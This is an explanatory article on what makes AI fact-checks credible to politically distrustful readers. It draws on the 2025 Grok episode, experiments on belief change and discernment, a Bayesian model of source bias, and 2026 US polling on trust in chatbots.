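# What makes an AI system's factual judgments credible to people who distrust it

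## Background: AI fact-checks, distrust and how credibility is measured

An AI fact-check is an AI system's judgment on whether a specific claim is true. Most now come from large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and power chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. People request very large numbers of these fact-checks, often about politics, and many who read the answers suspect the systems of political bias. Researchers have studied what leads such readers to accept a judgment anyway, mostly with American participants.

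In June 2025, a user on the social media platform X asked Grok, the platform's built-in chatbot, whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. The question appeared under a post claiming that support for the Democratic Party was faltering. Grok replied that right-wing violence had been "more frequent and deadly", according to The Independent's *Elon Musk calls Grok answer a 'major fail'*. Elon Musk, the owner of X, called the answer "objectively false" and accused Grok of "parroting legacy media". When another user asked Grok whether it agreed with Musk, it replied that it did not fully agree and cited a count of 267 right-wing incidents and 91 deaths, according to Gizmodo. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported that the original answer was correct and also held for the period since at least 2001. Within weeks,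 Grok had new instructions to assume some media bias, and Fortune (2025) reported that users were accusing it of a conservative slant.

### Forms of fact-check

AI fact-checks come in several forms, which differ mainly in how much reasoning they show readers. The simplest form is a verdict of true, false or unverifiable. A warning label is a short notice on a post saying that its content is disputed or false. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024) gives "False Information. Checked by independent fact-checkers" as a typical example. The second sentence of that label is a source label, which tells readers who produced the judgment. Replacing "independent fact-checkers" with "AI" is about the simplest experiment possible in this field.

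A written note adds a few sentences of context. In X's Community Notes, the best-known example, users propose and rate notes on posts. A conversation also lets the reader object, ask for sources and get an answer to the objection. Grok's replies on X fall somewhere between a note and a conversation. A user tags the bot with a question like "is this accurate?" and, according to PolitiFact, often gets a public reply of under 450 characters. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted about 1.67 million such requests in English to Grok and its rival Perplexity between February and September 2025.

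### From professional checkers to crowds and chatbots

In the late 2010s and early 2020s, professionals did most fact-checking. Glauser (2026), in *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?*, describes how Facebook and Twitter (now X) used algorithms to pick out possibly false articles and had outside fact-checkers verify them. According to PolitiFact, a partner of Facebook's parent company Meta, Meta flagged material, and the fact-checkers chose which claims to examine and did original reporting on them. Meta then reduced the reach of whatever they found false or misleading and notified people who had shared it.

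The arrangement had a legitimacy problem, at least in the United States. In a 2019 Pew Research Center survey, 70% of Republicans said that fact-checkers tend to favour one side. Hegemann, in *The effects of different fact-checking interventions on engagement with political misinformation*, connects such criticism to what people share on Twitter, where pro-Trump and conservative accounts shared more misinformation and fact-checkers therefore flagged them more often. That pattern is easy to complain about, but it is poor evidence of either bias or fairness, because both a biased checker and one applying the same standard to everybody would produce it.

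On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its eight-year partnership with US fact-checkers. According to Sanders and Catalanello (2025), in *Meta ending third-party fact-checking partnership with US partners, including PolitiFact*, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg cited the political environment after Donald Trump's election victory and a wish to return to "free expression". The replacement would resemble Community Notes, where a note becomes prominent only if people from across the political spectrum rate it well. Two months later X users became able to tag Grok in posts, and many people took their questions to it. By the autumn of 2026 voters were using chatbots to research their ballots for the midterm elections, as Javaid (2026) reported in *Voters are increasingly using AI chatbots to fact-check and compare candidates*. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers.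 Their answers can mislead voters*, cites a Pew survey in which about half of American adults said they use chatbots.

Asmolov (2026), in *Fact-checking in the multipolar AI order*, argues that crowd systems leave disagreement visible, whereas an LLM concentrates the power to define what counts as false in an opaque system that readers often treat as neutral. The paper's main examples come from outside the United States. State-backed projects in Russia, such as "War on Fakes", already use the language of fact-checking to endorse official accounts and dismiss others, and Russian chatbots heavily censor topics related to the war in Ukraine. Readers there may be right to distrust an AI's verdict.

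### Credibility, reliability, trust and belief

Credibility is how far an audience believes a source or its judgment, whether or not the source is right. Reliability is how often the source's judgments are correct. Musk's reaction to Grok shows that a correct answer can have no credibility with the person reading it. The reverse also happened that June. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes X users adopting Grok as a fact-checker during the conflict, though it fact-checked the conflict badly. A system can become more credible by being more accurate, but also by giving each audience the answers it likes.

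Trust in a source also differs from belief in one claim, because trust is a standing attitude that a person has before seeing any particular judgment. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) measured the two separately in *Just the Facts*. US adults first said how far they agreed with the statement "I generally trust new AI technologies like ChatGPT". Each then described a conspiracy theory they found convincing, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, discussed it with an LLM that argued against it, and rated their belief again.

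Pooling three experiments with 2,594 people, Costello and colleagues found that each additional point on a seven-point trust scale went with about 2.1 points more belief change. But people one standard deviation below average in trust still moved by 10.7 points, relative to similar people who had talked with the AI about something else. The researchers ran this analysis after the fact, and it covered conspiracy theories, which differ from everyday party-political claims. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a survey answer about trust as a prediction of how someone will respond to a specific argument.

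### Three kinds of distrust

"Distrust" covers at least three attitudes in these studies.

One kind of distrust is of AI in general, whoever built it. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) tested for something close to this in an experiment on a probability sample of British adults. The experiment showed all participants text and told half of them that an AI had generated it. The label lowered perceived accuracy but had limited effects beyond that.

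Another kind is distrust of a particular company or model. Someone may think ChatGPT is "woke" but trust Grok, or the other way round. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), Republicans who had received no message about bias were more likely than Democrats to say that ChatGPT leaned against their party. Messages alleging such a bias raised this perception in both parties, and the difference between them was no longer statistically significant. This kind of distrust therefore depends partly on what people have heard about a product, and it can change even if the product stays the same.

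The last is distrust of any source that contradicts one's own side. Researchers call a claim or source congruent if it is favourable to the reader's political side and incongruent if it is unfavourable. Motivated reasoning is judging evidence by whether its conclusion is welcome. A reader who does this would reject an incongruent verdict from a professor or a newspaper as readily as one from an AI.

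A single remark rarely shows whether someone distrusts AI, distrusts a particular model or resists the conclusion. Musk's complaint was about the sources Grok relied on, but it was prompted by an answer that conflicted with his views. Experiments can better separate these attitudes. If researchers keep the verdict fixed and change only the source label, a difference in belief reflects what readers think of AI or of the named model. If they keep the source fixed and vary which side the verdict helps, a difference points to resistance to the conclusion. The distinction matters in practice because a different chatbot may satisfy someone who objects to OpenAI but won't satisfy someone who objects to the answer.

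### The anatomy of an experiment

He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, ran a fairly typical study. They began with 200 recent political headlines, half of them false, and asked a separate group of 356 people how good each would be for Democrats or Republicans if true. After dropping those with no clear lean, they drew 132 headlines, with equal numbers of true left-leaning, false left-leaning, true right-leaning and false right-leaning ones.

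In the first of two experiments, 412 US adults rated their trust in eight headlines on a five-point scale. They then asked a chatbot about each headline and, after at least one exchange, rated their trust again. The chatbot opened with a verdict, gave reasons in under 300 words and cited news sources. It had left-leaning instructions and sources for four headlines and right-leaning ones for the other four, in random order. Between the two ratings, trust rose by an average of 0.93 points when the chatbot correctly called a true headline true, and fell by an average of 0.78 when it correctly called a false one false.

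A difference between people's answers before and after a fact-check does not show that the fact-check caused the change. Extreme first answers tend to be followed by milder ones by chance, an effect called regression to the mean. The usual remedy is to assign people at random to the fact-check or to something else. He and colleagues gave everyone a fact-check and randomised the order of the chatbots, so their design is better suited to comparing two chatbots than to comparing a chatbot with nothing. In their second experiment, Costello and colleagues included a control group that chatted with the AI about unrelated matters, such as whether cats or dogs make better companions. Belief in the conspiracy theory fell by 14.6 points after the full dialogue about it and by 1.4 points in the control group, so that dialogue accounts for roughly 13 points of the drop.

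He and colleagues used a within-subjects design, in which each person experiences several conditions and acts as their own comparison. In a between-subjects design, different people experience different conditions, which requires a larger sample but makes it harder for participants to notice what the researchers are varying. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) used a between-subjects design in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, dividing 2,159 Americans among groups that saw 40 headlines with no fact-checks, with human fact-checks, with ChatGPT's, or with a button that revealed ChatGPT's.

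They also preregistered the study, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data so that they could not later choose whichever comparison looked best. They expected ChatGPT's checks to help, but the planned analysis found no significant benefit. They then broke down the results to find out why, but this analysis was exploratory and so carries less weight.

### What the outcomes measure

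Studies that seem to disagree about AI fact-checks have often measured different things.

*Perceived credibility of the message* is how accurate, trustworthy or convincing the text seems to the reader. It is easy to ask about but can be superficial. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), readers compared scientific texts with versions that had passed through a long chain of AI systems. They rated the processed versions as more credible, by 0.64 points for one text and 0.90 for another, without a matching change in what they intended to do.

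*Belief* concerns the claim itself, and the before-and-after rating measures it most directly. However, *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) reports a noticeable gap between the position an AI's answer took and the position participants thought it took. It also reports that belief did not change in 22.1% of cases.

*Discernment* is the gap between a person's belief in true claims and belief in false ones. Someone who believes 60% of true headlines and 25% of false ones has a discernment of 35 points. The measure includes true claims because a fact-checker that made people doubt everything would also lower their belief in false ones. In DeVerna and colleagues' study, ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, correctly judged 90% of the false headlines but only 15% of the true ones; it called a fifth of the true ones false and was unsure about most of the rest. Its fact-checks did not improve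 discernment, while human fact-checks raised it by 18 points. A source can therefore be excellent at identifying falsehoods without improving discernment. The study is weak evidence about current systems, since the chatbots in He and colleagues' study, which used GPT-5.1 with web search, correctly labelled between 80% and 91% of true headlines.

*Willingness to share* something can differ from belief in it, because people share things for reasons other than thinking them true. DeVerna and colleagues asked separate groups about sharing and belief, because asking about accuracy can itself affect sharing. Willingness to share true headlines rose by 11 points when ChatGPT had correctly confirmed them. In the belief group, the two significant effects of seeing ChatGPT's checks were both harmful. People believed true headlines less when ChatGPT had wrongly called them false, and they believed false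 headlines more when it was unsure about them.

Human fact-checkers' labels show a similar pattern. Martel and Rand's *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (2024) pooled 21 experiments with 14,133 participants. According to Maldita.es' *Fact-checking works* (2024), labels cut belief in false posts by an average of 27.6% and willingness to share them by 24.7%. Among people with low trust in fact-checkers, the figures were 12.9% and 16.7%, so willingness to share fell more than belief. Perhaps some of them did not accept the verdict but preferred not to share a post with a warning.

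*Behaviour* is what people do, and the hardest outcome to observe without a platform's own data. Hegemann approximated it with a simulated Facebook-like feed, in which 1,450 Republicans could like, share or comment on posts containing real statements by Donald Trump. Among those who engaged with anything, labels reduced engagement with false posts from 57.5% to 55.7%. Martel and Rand found much larger changes in stated intentions, but the two studies differ in too many other ways for a direct comparison.

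Hegemann's data also give a simple example of an interaction effect, which is present when the effect of one thing depends on another. Without labels, participants engaged with true posts 1.5 percentage points more often than with false ones. With labels the gap was 4.4 points, because the labels lowered engagement with false posts and, if anything, slightly raised it for true ones. The interaction is the difference between those gaps, 2.9 points. Much of the research on distrust tests for interactions in which the effect of a fact-check depends on the reader's party. *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (2025) found one for ChatGPT's accuracy labels, but it was small compared with the overall effect of the labels. An interaction with politics can therefore be statistically significant even when readers on both sides move in the same direction,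 one side further than the other.

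## Theory: what should change a distrustful person's mind

The same verdict can lower one reader's belief in a claim much less than another's. Whether the less persuaded reader is being unreasonable depends on what they already thought about the claim and the source. We can use probability theory to work out how much a reader with given opinions should change their mind, and therefore which remedies ought to work on a distrustful reader.

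### Expertise, trustworthiness and bias

In the mid-twentieth century, the American psychologist Carl Hovland and colleagues divided a source's credibility into expertise and trustworthiness. *A method for evaluating cognitively informed micro-targeted campaign strategies* defines expertise as the source's ability to give accurate information and trustworthiness as its intention to do so. In *The influence of source credibility on communication effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) found that people at first discounted material from "untrustworthy" sources, but that this scepticism faded as they stopped connecting the content with its source. An experiment that measures belief straight after a fact-check may therefore overstate how much the source matters later.

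Researchers later began to treat perceived bias as a separate component of credibility. Birnbaum and Stegner (1979) argued for splitting credibility into expertise, bias and the point of view of the person judging, and found that people who identified with a seller gave more weight to a high estimate. *The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model* (Young and de‐Wit, 2025) uses a thought experiment to show why bias is not simply a lack of expertise or honesty. A politician keeps defending the party's failed policies. Someone who concluded only that the politician is usually wrong would expect another wrong answer about a policy that had succeeded. But listeners have learned which way the politician's errors go, so they expect the politician to praise that policy too, even though the praise is correct this time.

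A biased source may be sincere, because its bias can come from the information it relies on. Musk, for example, complained about Grok's sources without accusing the chatbot of lying.

### Testimony as evidence

Philosophers and psychologists who model testimony treat it much as a doctor treats a test result. A verdict of "false" means little if the source often calls true claims false, just as a positive test means little if healthy people usually test positive too. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, quantifies how much a verdict should count.

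The models differ in how they describe a bad source. In the model by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, a reliable source reports the truth and an unreliable one answers at random (described in Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018, *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*). The psychologist Ulrike Hahn and colleagues separate honest mistakes from lies. Young and de‐Wit add bias. In their model, an impartial source's answer depends on the truth and the source's expertise, while a fully biased source's answer depends only on which side the claim helps.

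Suppose a reader gives a claim that favours their own side an 80% chance of being true, and an AI labels it false. The reader thinks the AI labels 90% of false claims and 10% of true ones as false. Out of 100 such claims, 80 would be true. The AI would label 8 of those as false, along with 18 of the 20 false claims. So 8 of its 26 "false" labels would be wrong, and the reader's belief in the claim should drop to 8/26, or about 31%.

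Now suppose the reader thinks the AI is biased and labels as false 80% of the true claims from their side. Out of 100 claims, 80 of them true, it would label as false 64 of the true claims and 18 of the false ones. The reader's belief in a claim labeled false should then fall only from 80% to 64/82, or about 78%. A third source is an organization on the reader's own side, which the reader expects to be lenient. If the reader expects it to label as false half of the false claims and 5% of the true ones, the same label should lower their belief to 4/14, or about 29%.

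| The reader's view of the source | Says "false" of false claims | Says "false" of true claims | Belief after "false" | Belief after "true" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair AI | 90% | 10% | 31% | 97% |
| AI biased against the reader's side | 90% | 80% | 78% | 89% |
| Body on the reader's own side | 50% | 5% | 29% | 88% |

On an even mix of true and false claims from its own side, the friendly body would be right about 73% of the time, against 90% for the fair AI. Its verdict of "false" is still slightly more persuasive than the AI's, because it so rarely calls a true claim false. How persuasive a verdict is depends on the ratio between the two error-related columns, and a source can have a good ratio for one verdict and a poor one for the other.

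A fact-check should backfire if the reader thinks the AI is more likely to call a claim false when it is true than when it is false. Suppose a reader is 80% sure of a claim from their own side, and expects the AI to call 95% of that side's true claims false but only 60% of its false ones. If the AI calls the claim false, the reader's belief in it should rise to about 86%. Collins and colleagues tested whether people ever count a source's word as evidence against a claim, using everyday claims such as a cough remedy recommended by either a nurse or a drug addict. On a scale from 0 to 10, claims from reliable sources became 1.84 points more convincing, and claims from unreliable ones became 0.72 points less convincing. In a second sample, the changes were 2.23 points up and 1.73 down. People do therefore count the word of some sources as evidence against a claim, although "drug addict" is a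 far more extreme description than those usually applied to a chatbot.

### How an unwelcome verdict lowers trust in its source

So far this section has assumed that the reader has a fixed opinion of the AI. Most people are less sure, and the verdict itself gives them a reason to revise their opinion. *Knowledge through social networks* describes two strategies for people who know nothing about a source. They can assume it is moderately reliable or, as here, judge it by how plausible its claims sound.

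Suppose the same reader now thinks the AI is equally likely to be the fair one or the biased one. A "false" verdict is evidence of bias, because the fair AI would call 26 in 100 such claims false and the biased one 82 in 100. After that verdict, the reader's belief in the claim should fall from 80% to 67%, and their estimate of the chance that the AI is fair should fall from 50% to 24%. If the AI then rejects another equally plausible claim from the reader's side, belief in that claim should fall only from 80% to 74%, and the estimated chance that the AI is fair should fall to 9%.

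A reader on the other side, who gave the first claim a 20% chance of being true, should lower that to 11% after the same verdict, and should lower the chance that the AI is fair only from 50% to 46%. After a few more verdicts, the two readers will disagree about the AI as well as the claims, even though neither wanted a particular answer.

People revise their opinions in this way, at least roughly. Collins and colleagues found that unexpected claims lowered ratings of a source's reliability by 1.12 points out of 10 in one experiment, while expected claims raised them by 0.45. The rise appeared again in the second sample, but the fall was too small and uncertain to confirm. Young and de‐Wit suggest that this process could drive polarisation, as partisans attribute their opponents' apparent errors to bias and then discount whatever those opponents say next.

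This sort of discounting is reasonable only relative to the opinions a reader starts with. If the 80% came from one-sided news, or the suspicion of the AI came from a politician's complaint, a reader who calculates correctly from that mistaken starting point can still be wrong and very hard to persuade.

### Telling it apart from motivated reasoning

Motivated reasoning adds a preference to the calculation. The Cultural Cognition Project, which studies how values shape beliefs about facts, describes the political version as a case in which a person's outlook determines how much weight new evidence gets. Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, writes it as an extra term in Bayes' rule:

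log-odds after = log-odds before + weight of the evidence + φ × (attractiveness of the conclusion)

Here φ is a person's susceptibility to motivated reasoning. If φ is zero, the formula is ordinary Bayesian updating. *Bayes or Pascal?* (Rigoli, 2026) also adds a term for value to Bayesian inference.

Someone who rejects an unwelcome verdict may have a high φ or may believe that the AI treats their side unfairly, and a survey would record the same answer in either case. *Bayesian or biased?* identifies a related fault in earlier experiments, which tended to focus on people's political identities rather than their more specific prior beliefs.

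Thaler solved this by giving people messages that contained no information about their source. About 1,000 Americans answered factual questions on subjects such as crime and climate change. For each question, they chose a number that they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They were then told that the true answer was above or below their number, and had to say whether the message was more likely to come from a source that was always right or one that was always wrong. Since they had just called "above" and "below" equally likely, neither message should have affected their trust. Yet they thought messages that suited their party were 9 percentage points more likely to come from the truthful source than messages that suited the other party. The difference was statistically significant on eight of the nine political topics, and ratings on neutral topics fell in between.

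That is good evidence that motivated reasoning exists and is moderate in size, though the messages were very artificial. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, used real American ballot propositions and relied on another property of Bayes' rule, that the order of the evidence should not matter. If people evaluate reasons in a partisan way, learning which party supports a proposition should have more effect before they read the reasons than after. Endorsements from a participant's own party had more than twice the effect of a favourable reason, but their effect was no larger when they came first.

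In a second study, Little and Nunnari told participants to argue for or against a proposition. Among people who learned their side only after reading the information, those arguing in favour were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for the proposition than those arguing against. Among people who knew their side from the start, the difference was nearly 12%. Arguing seems to trigger motivated reasoning more readily than party loyalty does. People who tag a chatbot during a quarrel on X are arguing, so they may be harder to persuade than people reading quietly in a survey.

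The same logic suggests a direct test for AI fact-checks. Before showing readers a verdict, researchers could ask how likely they think the claim is to be true, and how often they think the AI would label each side's claims false, both when those claims are true and when they are false. The answers imply how much the verdict should change a reader's belief. A reader whose belief changes less than that after unwelcome verdicts, but not after welcome ones, is probably resisting the conclusion. Claims that a reader finds plausible but would prefer to be false are also useful, because the verdict the reader expects differs from the one they want. The test would still miss any motivated reasoning that had already shaped the reader's opinion of the AI.

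### What could persuade a reasonable sceptic

The philosopher Goldman (2001) asks in *Experts* how a novice can justifiably trust one expert over a rival without becoming an expert. He considers the arguments each expert gives, agreement from other experts, appraisals such as credentials, signs of interest or bias, and past track records. Most of these have a counterpart in the design of an AI fact-check, and the worked example shows how much each should help.

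**Evidence the reader can check.** Goldman calls a statement esoteric if a novice cannot judge its truth and exoteric if a novice can. An AI that cites a court record makes part of an esoteric verdict exoteric, because the reader can open the record and see what it contains. Suppose a reader is 80% confident in a claim and the AI cites a court record against it. If the reader thinks such a record would turn up for 60% of false claims and 5% of true ones, their confidence should fall to 25%, even if the AI is biased. But a biased AI might search selectively. If the reader thinks it could find such a record for 40% of true claims, and still 60% of false ones, their confidence should fall only to 73%.

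The evidence has to be hard to produce when the claim is false, and a long list of links can be easy to produce even then. Eloquence is an even poorer guide. Goldman allows that a speaker who answers every objection may well know more than a rival who cannot, but warns that skilled debaters can seem better informed than they are. Chatbots answer nearly everything quickly and smoothly.

**Statements against interest.** A statement against interest is a judgment that goes against what people would expect its source to want. In the table, the biased AI's "false" moves the reader's belief by only 2 points, while its "true" moves it by 9. If the reader thought this AI would call just 2% of their side's false claims "true", instead of 10%, its "true" would raise belief to 98%. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of reports with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable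 conclusions, against 5% of those with pharmaceutical sponsors. Companies may sponsor more promising drugs, which would explain part of the gap. Even so, an unfavourable report from a company deserves particular attention.

Young and de‐Wit found the effect in their first experiment, where 145 British participants judged what a listener should believe about government policies in a fictional country. Sources were more persuasive when they spoke against the party they usually supported, by a larger margin than the model had predicted. The fictional setting excluded participants' own loyalties, so partisans may well react differently to real disputes. Petty, Fleming and colleagues (2002), in *Individual Versus Group Interest Violation*, suggest that the usual account, in which people trust an unexpected position more and scrutinise it less, holds only if the position violates the speaker's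 individual self-interest. It is unclear what would count as a chatbot's self-interest, or whether readers would consider the company's instead.

Goldman thinks a **track record** may be a novice's best evidence. Few people can predict an eclipse, but anyone in the right place at the time can see whether the prediction was correct. For a reader unsure whether an AI is fair, the useful cases are those where it confirmed true claims from the reader's own side. In the example, the fair AI confirms such claims 90% of the time and the biased one 20%. Two confirmations raise the chance that the AI is fair from 50% to 95%. If it then calls a claim false, the reader's belief in that claim falls to 37%, rather than the 67% it would fall to without the track record.

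An overall accuracy figure is much weaker evidence. Suppose an AI judges equal numbers of true and false claims from each side and is right 90% of the time, but every error is a true claim from the reader's side that it calls false. It would reject 40% of those true claims, so a verdict of "false" should lower this reader's belief only to about 62%. A sceptic may therefore be right to discount "90% accurate" unless accuracy is reported separately for each side. Political claims are also harder to settle than eclipse predictions, so there may be few that both sides accept as settled.

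In their second experiment, Young and de‐Wit told 724 people whether a newspaper's first claim agreed with the evidence. This changed how biased and how expert the newspaper seemed, but had no statistically significant effect on how persuasive its next claim was. One claim is a very short record, so the result is only weak evidence that a longer record would have no effect.

**Agreement between opposed sources.** The AI's verdict of "false" lowered belief in the claim to 67% for the reader who initially thought the AI equally likely to be fair or biased. If the body on the reader's own side independently calls the claim false too, belief should fall to 17%. The reader's estimate of the chance that the AI is fair should also recover from 24% to 44%, still short of the initial 50%, because the AI's verdict now looks more like a correct answer than a hostile one.

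This depends on the endorser having judged the claim for itself. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Write H for the proposition in dispute, here that the claim is false, and X and Y for two sources that assert it. The combined weight of their testimony is

P(X | H) / P(X | not H) × P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)

If Y is just as likely to follow X whether H is true or false, the second fraction equals 1 and Y adds no evidence about H. This holds even if Y doesn't copy every time, so a follower who repeats 40% of the guru's opinions at random adds as little as one who repeats them all.

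If two fair AIs judge a claim independently and both call it false, a person's belief in it should fall from 80% to about 5%. If the second AI always copies the first, belief should fall only to 31%. If it copies half the time and judges independently otherwise, belief should fall to about 20%. Opposed political leanings help because no shared bias can explain the agreement, but they do not guarantee independence, since a conservative group and a liberal one might have asked the same chatbot.

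In *When experts disagree*, Coady argues that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that its formal proof rests on an illegitimate assumption. A follower's agreement can be informative, for instance, when the follower chose whom to follow by carefully checking track records, because that choice is evidence about the leader. If an organisation tested several AIs before adopting one, its agreement with that AI would add some evidence for a claim even if it never checked the claim itself.

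**Outside checks on the source.** In *The Democratic Dilemma*, Lupia and McCubbins (1998) point out that jurors often believe witnesses they have never met. Jurors need not know a witness's character because cross-examination can expose a lie and perjury law can punish it. Lupia (2004) sets out the underlying model, in which a speaker who may lie tells an uncertain voter that one option is better or worse than another. Without outside forces, the speaker persuades only if the voter thinks the speaker is knowledgeable and shares the voter's interests. Verification, penalties for lying and visible, substantial effort by the speaker can substitute for those beliefs.

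People do seem to consider interests in this way. In two experiments with 626 and 555 Americans, Oktar (*Rational Vigilance of Motivated Communication*, 2025) found that participants discounted advice from selfish speakers who stood to gain by misleading them, and trusted incentives more when both parties shared the pay-off. For AI fact-checks, verification looks like the most promising substitute. Effort is a weak signal because a chatbot can easily produce a detailed answer, and a penalty helps only if readers know about it and expect someone to enforce it.

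### The machine heuristic and algorithm aversion

The calculations above treat an AI like any other source, but readers may have general expectations about machines. The machine heuristic, a term from the communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar, is the rule of thumb that machines are more objective and accurate than people. In the model, a reader who uses it starts with a low estimate of bias. An AI label should then help most with people who suspect human fact-checkers of taking sides, as most Republicans in the 2019 Pew survey did. It should stop helping once they think a company's staff or the training text has made the machine politically biased.

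The rival theory, algorithm aversion, is that people are too reluctant to rely on algorithms. The best-known version concerns how people react to an algorithm's mistakes. In experiments by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, people who had seen an algorithm make forecasting errors became less willing to use it, even though it did better than a human forecaster. One possible reason is that people see a machine's error as a permanent defect rather than a lapse, as they would see a human's, so a single bad answer would be evidence about many future ones.

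The machine heuristic and algorithm aversion conflict over someone who sees an AI label for the first time, but both can be right about the same person at different times. Readers might trust an AI more than a human expert at first, then lose that trust faster after an error. An experiment that shows people one correct verdict labelled "AI" would then support the machine heuristic, and one in which they see the AI make a mistake would support algorithm aversion.

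### Predictions

Different things should work depending on whether readers are discounting reasonably or resisting the conclusion. The table treats the two separately, for an incongruent verdict of "false", though actual readers presumably do some of both.

| Change to the fact-check | If readers discount reasonably | If readers resist the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Credit it to an AI instead of human experts | Belief falls further among readers who think the AI less biased, and less far among those who think it more biased | The label makes little difference |
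| Make the AI appear to share the reader's politics | The verdict becomes much more persuasive | The verdict remains unpersuasive, and the AI loses standing with the reader |
| Show evidence that the reader can check | Distrust of the AI matters less, if the evidence would be hard to find for a true claim | Readers find fault with the evidence |
| State how accurate the AI is | A modest gain, larger if the figure covers the reader's own side | Readers dispute the figure |
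| Add an endorsement from the reader's side | A large gain if the endorser judged independently, and almost none if it copied | Readers turn against the endorser |

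## Surveys: who distrusts AI systems, and what stated distrust predicts

How far a verdict should move a distrustful reader depends on how fair and accurate that reader thinks the source is. American pollsters repeatedly asked people about AI systems in 2026 and found widespread distrust, with little difference between the parties, which is unusual in American politics. It is less clear whether people who say they distrust AI will reject its judgments.

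### Use and trust in 2026

The Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026*, based on a February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults, found that 49% used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024. It also found that 42% used them to search for information and 13% to get news. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reported that by August, 15% got news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% a year earlier, and 65% never did.

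Deliberately checking a political claim with a chatbot is rarer still. In October, 8% of adults were using chatbots for election information (Van Green 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). Of that group, 71%, or about 6% of adults, had checked the accuracy of something they came across elsewhere (Lee 2026, *AI 챗봇 선거 정보, 틀린 답보다 빠진 답이 문제다*). Many more people see AI answers without asking for them. In Pew's February survey, 60% of adults said they read the AI summaries above search results.

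Few people say they trust AI systems to judge what is factual. The polling centre AP-NORC surveyed 1,036 adults in July and August for *State of the Facts 2026*. Chatbots were the least trusted of 15 sources of information about the government, with 7% of adults trusting them a great deal or quite a bit and 71% only a little or not at all. Only 9% said they would be very or extremely likely to consider something factual because an AI had verified it, compared with 17% for the media and 49% for scientists.

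The answers depend heavily on the question, though. When AP-NORC asked the same people whether information from AI is "reliable and factual", 49% were not confident, which is well below 71% and down from 64% in 2024. Sixteen percent thought results from AI chat programs were always or often based on facts, close to the 18% who thought so of media reporting.

Some of these opinions also come from people with no experience of what they are judging. In a survey of 1,092 adults for the Media Insight Project's *The Evolving News Landscape* (2026), 69% said they never get news from chatbots. When later asked how much confidence they had in news from chatbots, only 50% chose the option for people who don't get any. At least a sixth of adults therefore rated a source they had said they never use. Experience does not necessarily reassure people, though. Haner reports that 57% of those who get news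 from chatbots see inaccurate information there at least sometimes.

### Party differences

The American Press Institute's survey report, *While average confidence in news sources remains low*, found no significant difference between Democrats' and Republicans' confidence in chatbots, but large differences in their confidence in news organisations.

Polls of voters also find distrust of AI. The Center Square's *Poll: Most Americans don't trust AI for news* (2026) reports that in June, 57% of 2,585 respondents had little or no trust in AI to give accurate and unbiased information about politics and current events. In May, a survey reported in Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) asked 1,892 registered voters whether AI tools or the candidates themselves give more accurate information about candidates. Only 14% chose AI, while 36% chose the candidates and 36% said neither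 was accurate.

| Answer | Source | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident in local news | American Press Institute | 25% | 14% |
| Confident in national news | American Press Institute | 22% | 9% |
| Trust AI on politics and current events | The Center Square | 34% | 39% |
| Very unlikely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates | Caucus AI | 60% | 54% |
| Not confident that US companies will develop AI responsibly | Pew Research Center | 65% | 53% |

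Where the parties do differ over AI, Republicans are the less suspicious side. (The Center Square describes its 39% and 34% as trusting AI "a great deal", but these shares look too high for that and probably include people who trust it somewhat.)

The American Press Institute found no significant gap between the parties, but a small one may still exist. Only 4% of adults had a great deal of confidence in chatbots, which leaves little room for the parties to differ, and a survey of this size could easily miss a difference of two or three points.

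The pattern is also unlikely to be permanent. In 2024 the parties were about equally doubtful that companies would develop AI responsibly, and the 12-point gap in the table opened within two years. Trust in other institutions has changed even faster. Between 2024 and 2026, as the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the share of Republicans with at least moderate trust in information from federal agencies rose from 26% to 49%, while the Democratic share fell from 72% to 41%, according to AP-NORC. Part of this shift may be reasonable, since different people now run the agencies. But if one party came to see chatbots as aligned with the other, today's small gap could grow quickly.

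In 2019, 70% of Republicans told Pew that human fact-checkers tend to favour one side. An AI might not do better with them, because their objection may be to fact-checking itself, whoever does it. In March 2022, before ChatGPT's release, Jia and Lee asked 1,003 adults how effective they considered social media fact-checking labels from professional fact-checkers, news organisations, algorithms or other users (*Journalistic interventions matter*, 2024). Republicans gave lower ratings than Democrats to labels from all four sources. Party accounted for about 6% of the variation in ratings, and the type of source for only about 1%.

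Respondents may have been judging the platforms as well as the labels, and an algorithm in 2022 was not a chatbot that could explain its judgments. Still, most of the 2026 polls cover chatbots as a source of news and information. Republicans who are fairly relaxed about that use may feel differently about a chatbot that labels their side's posts false.

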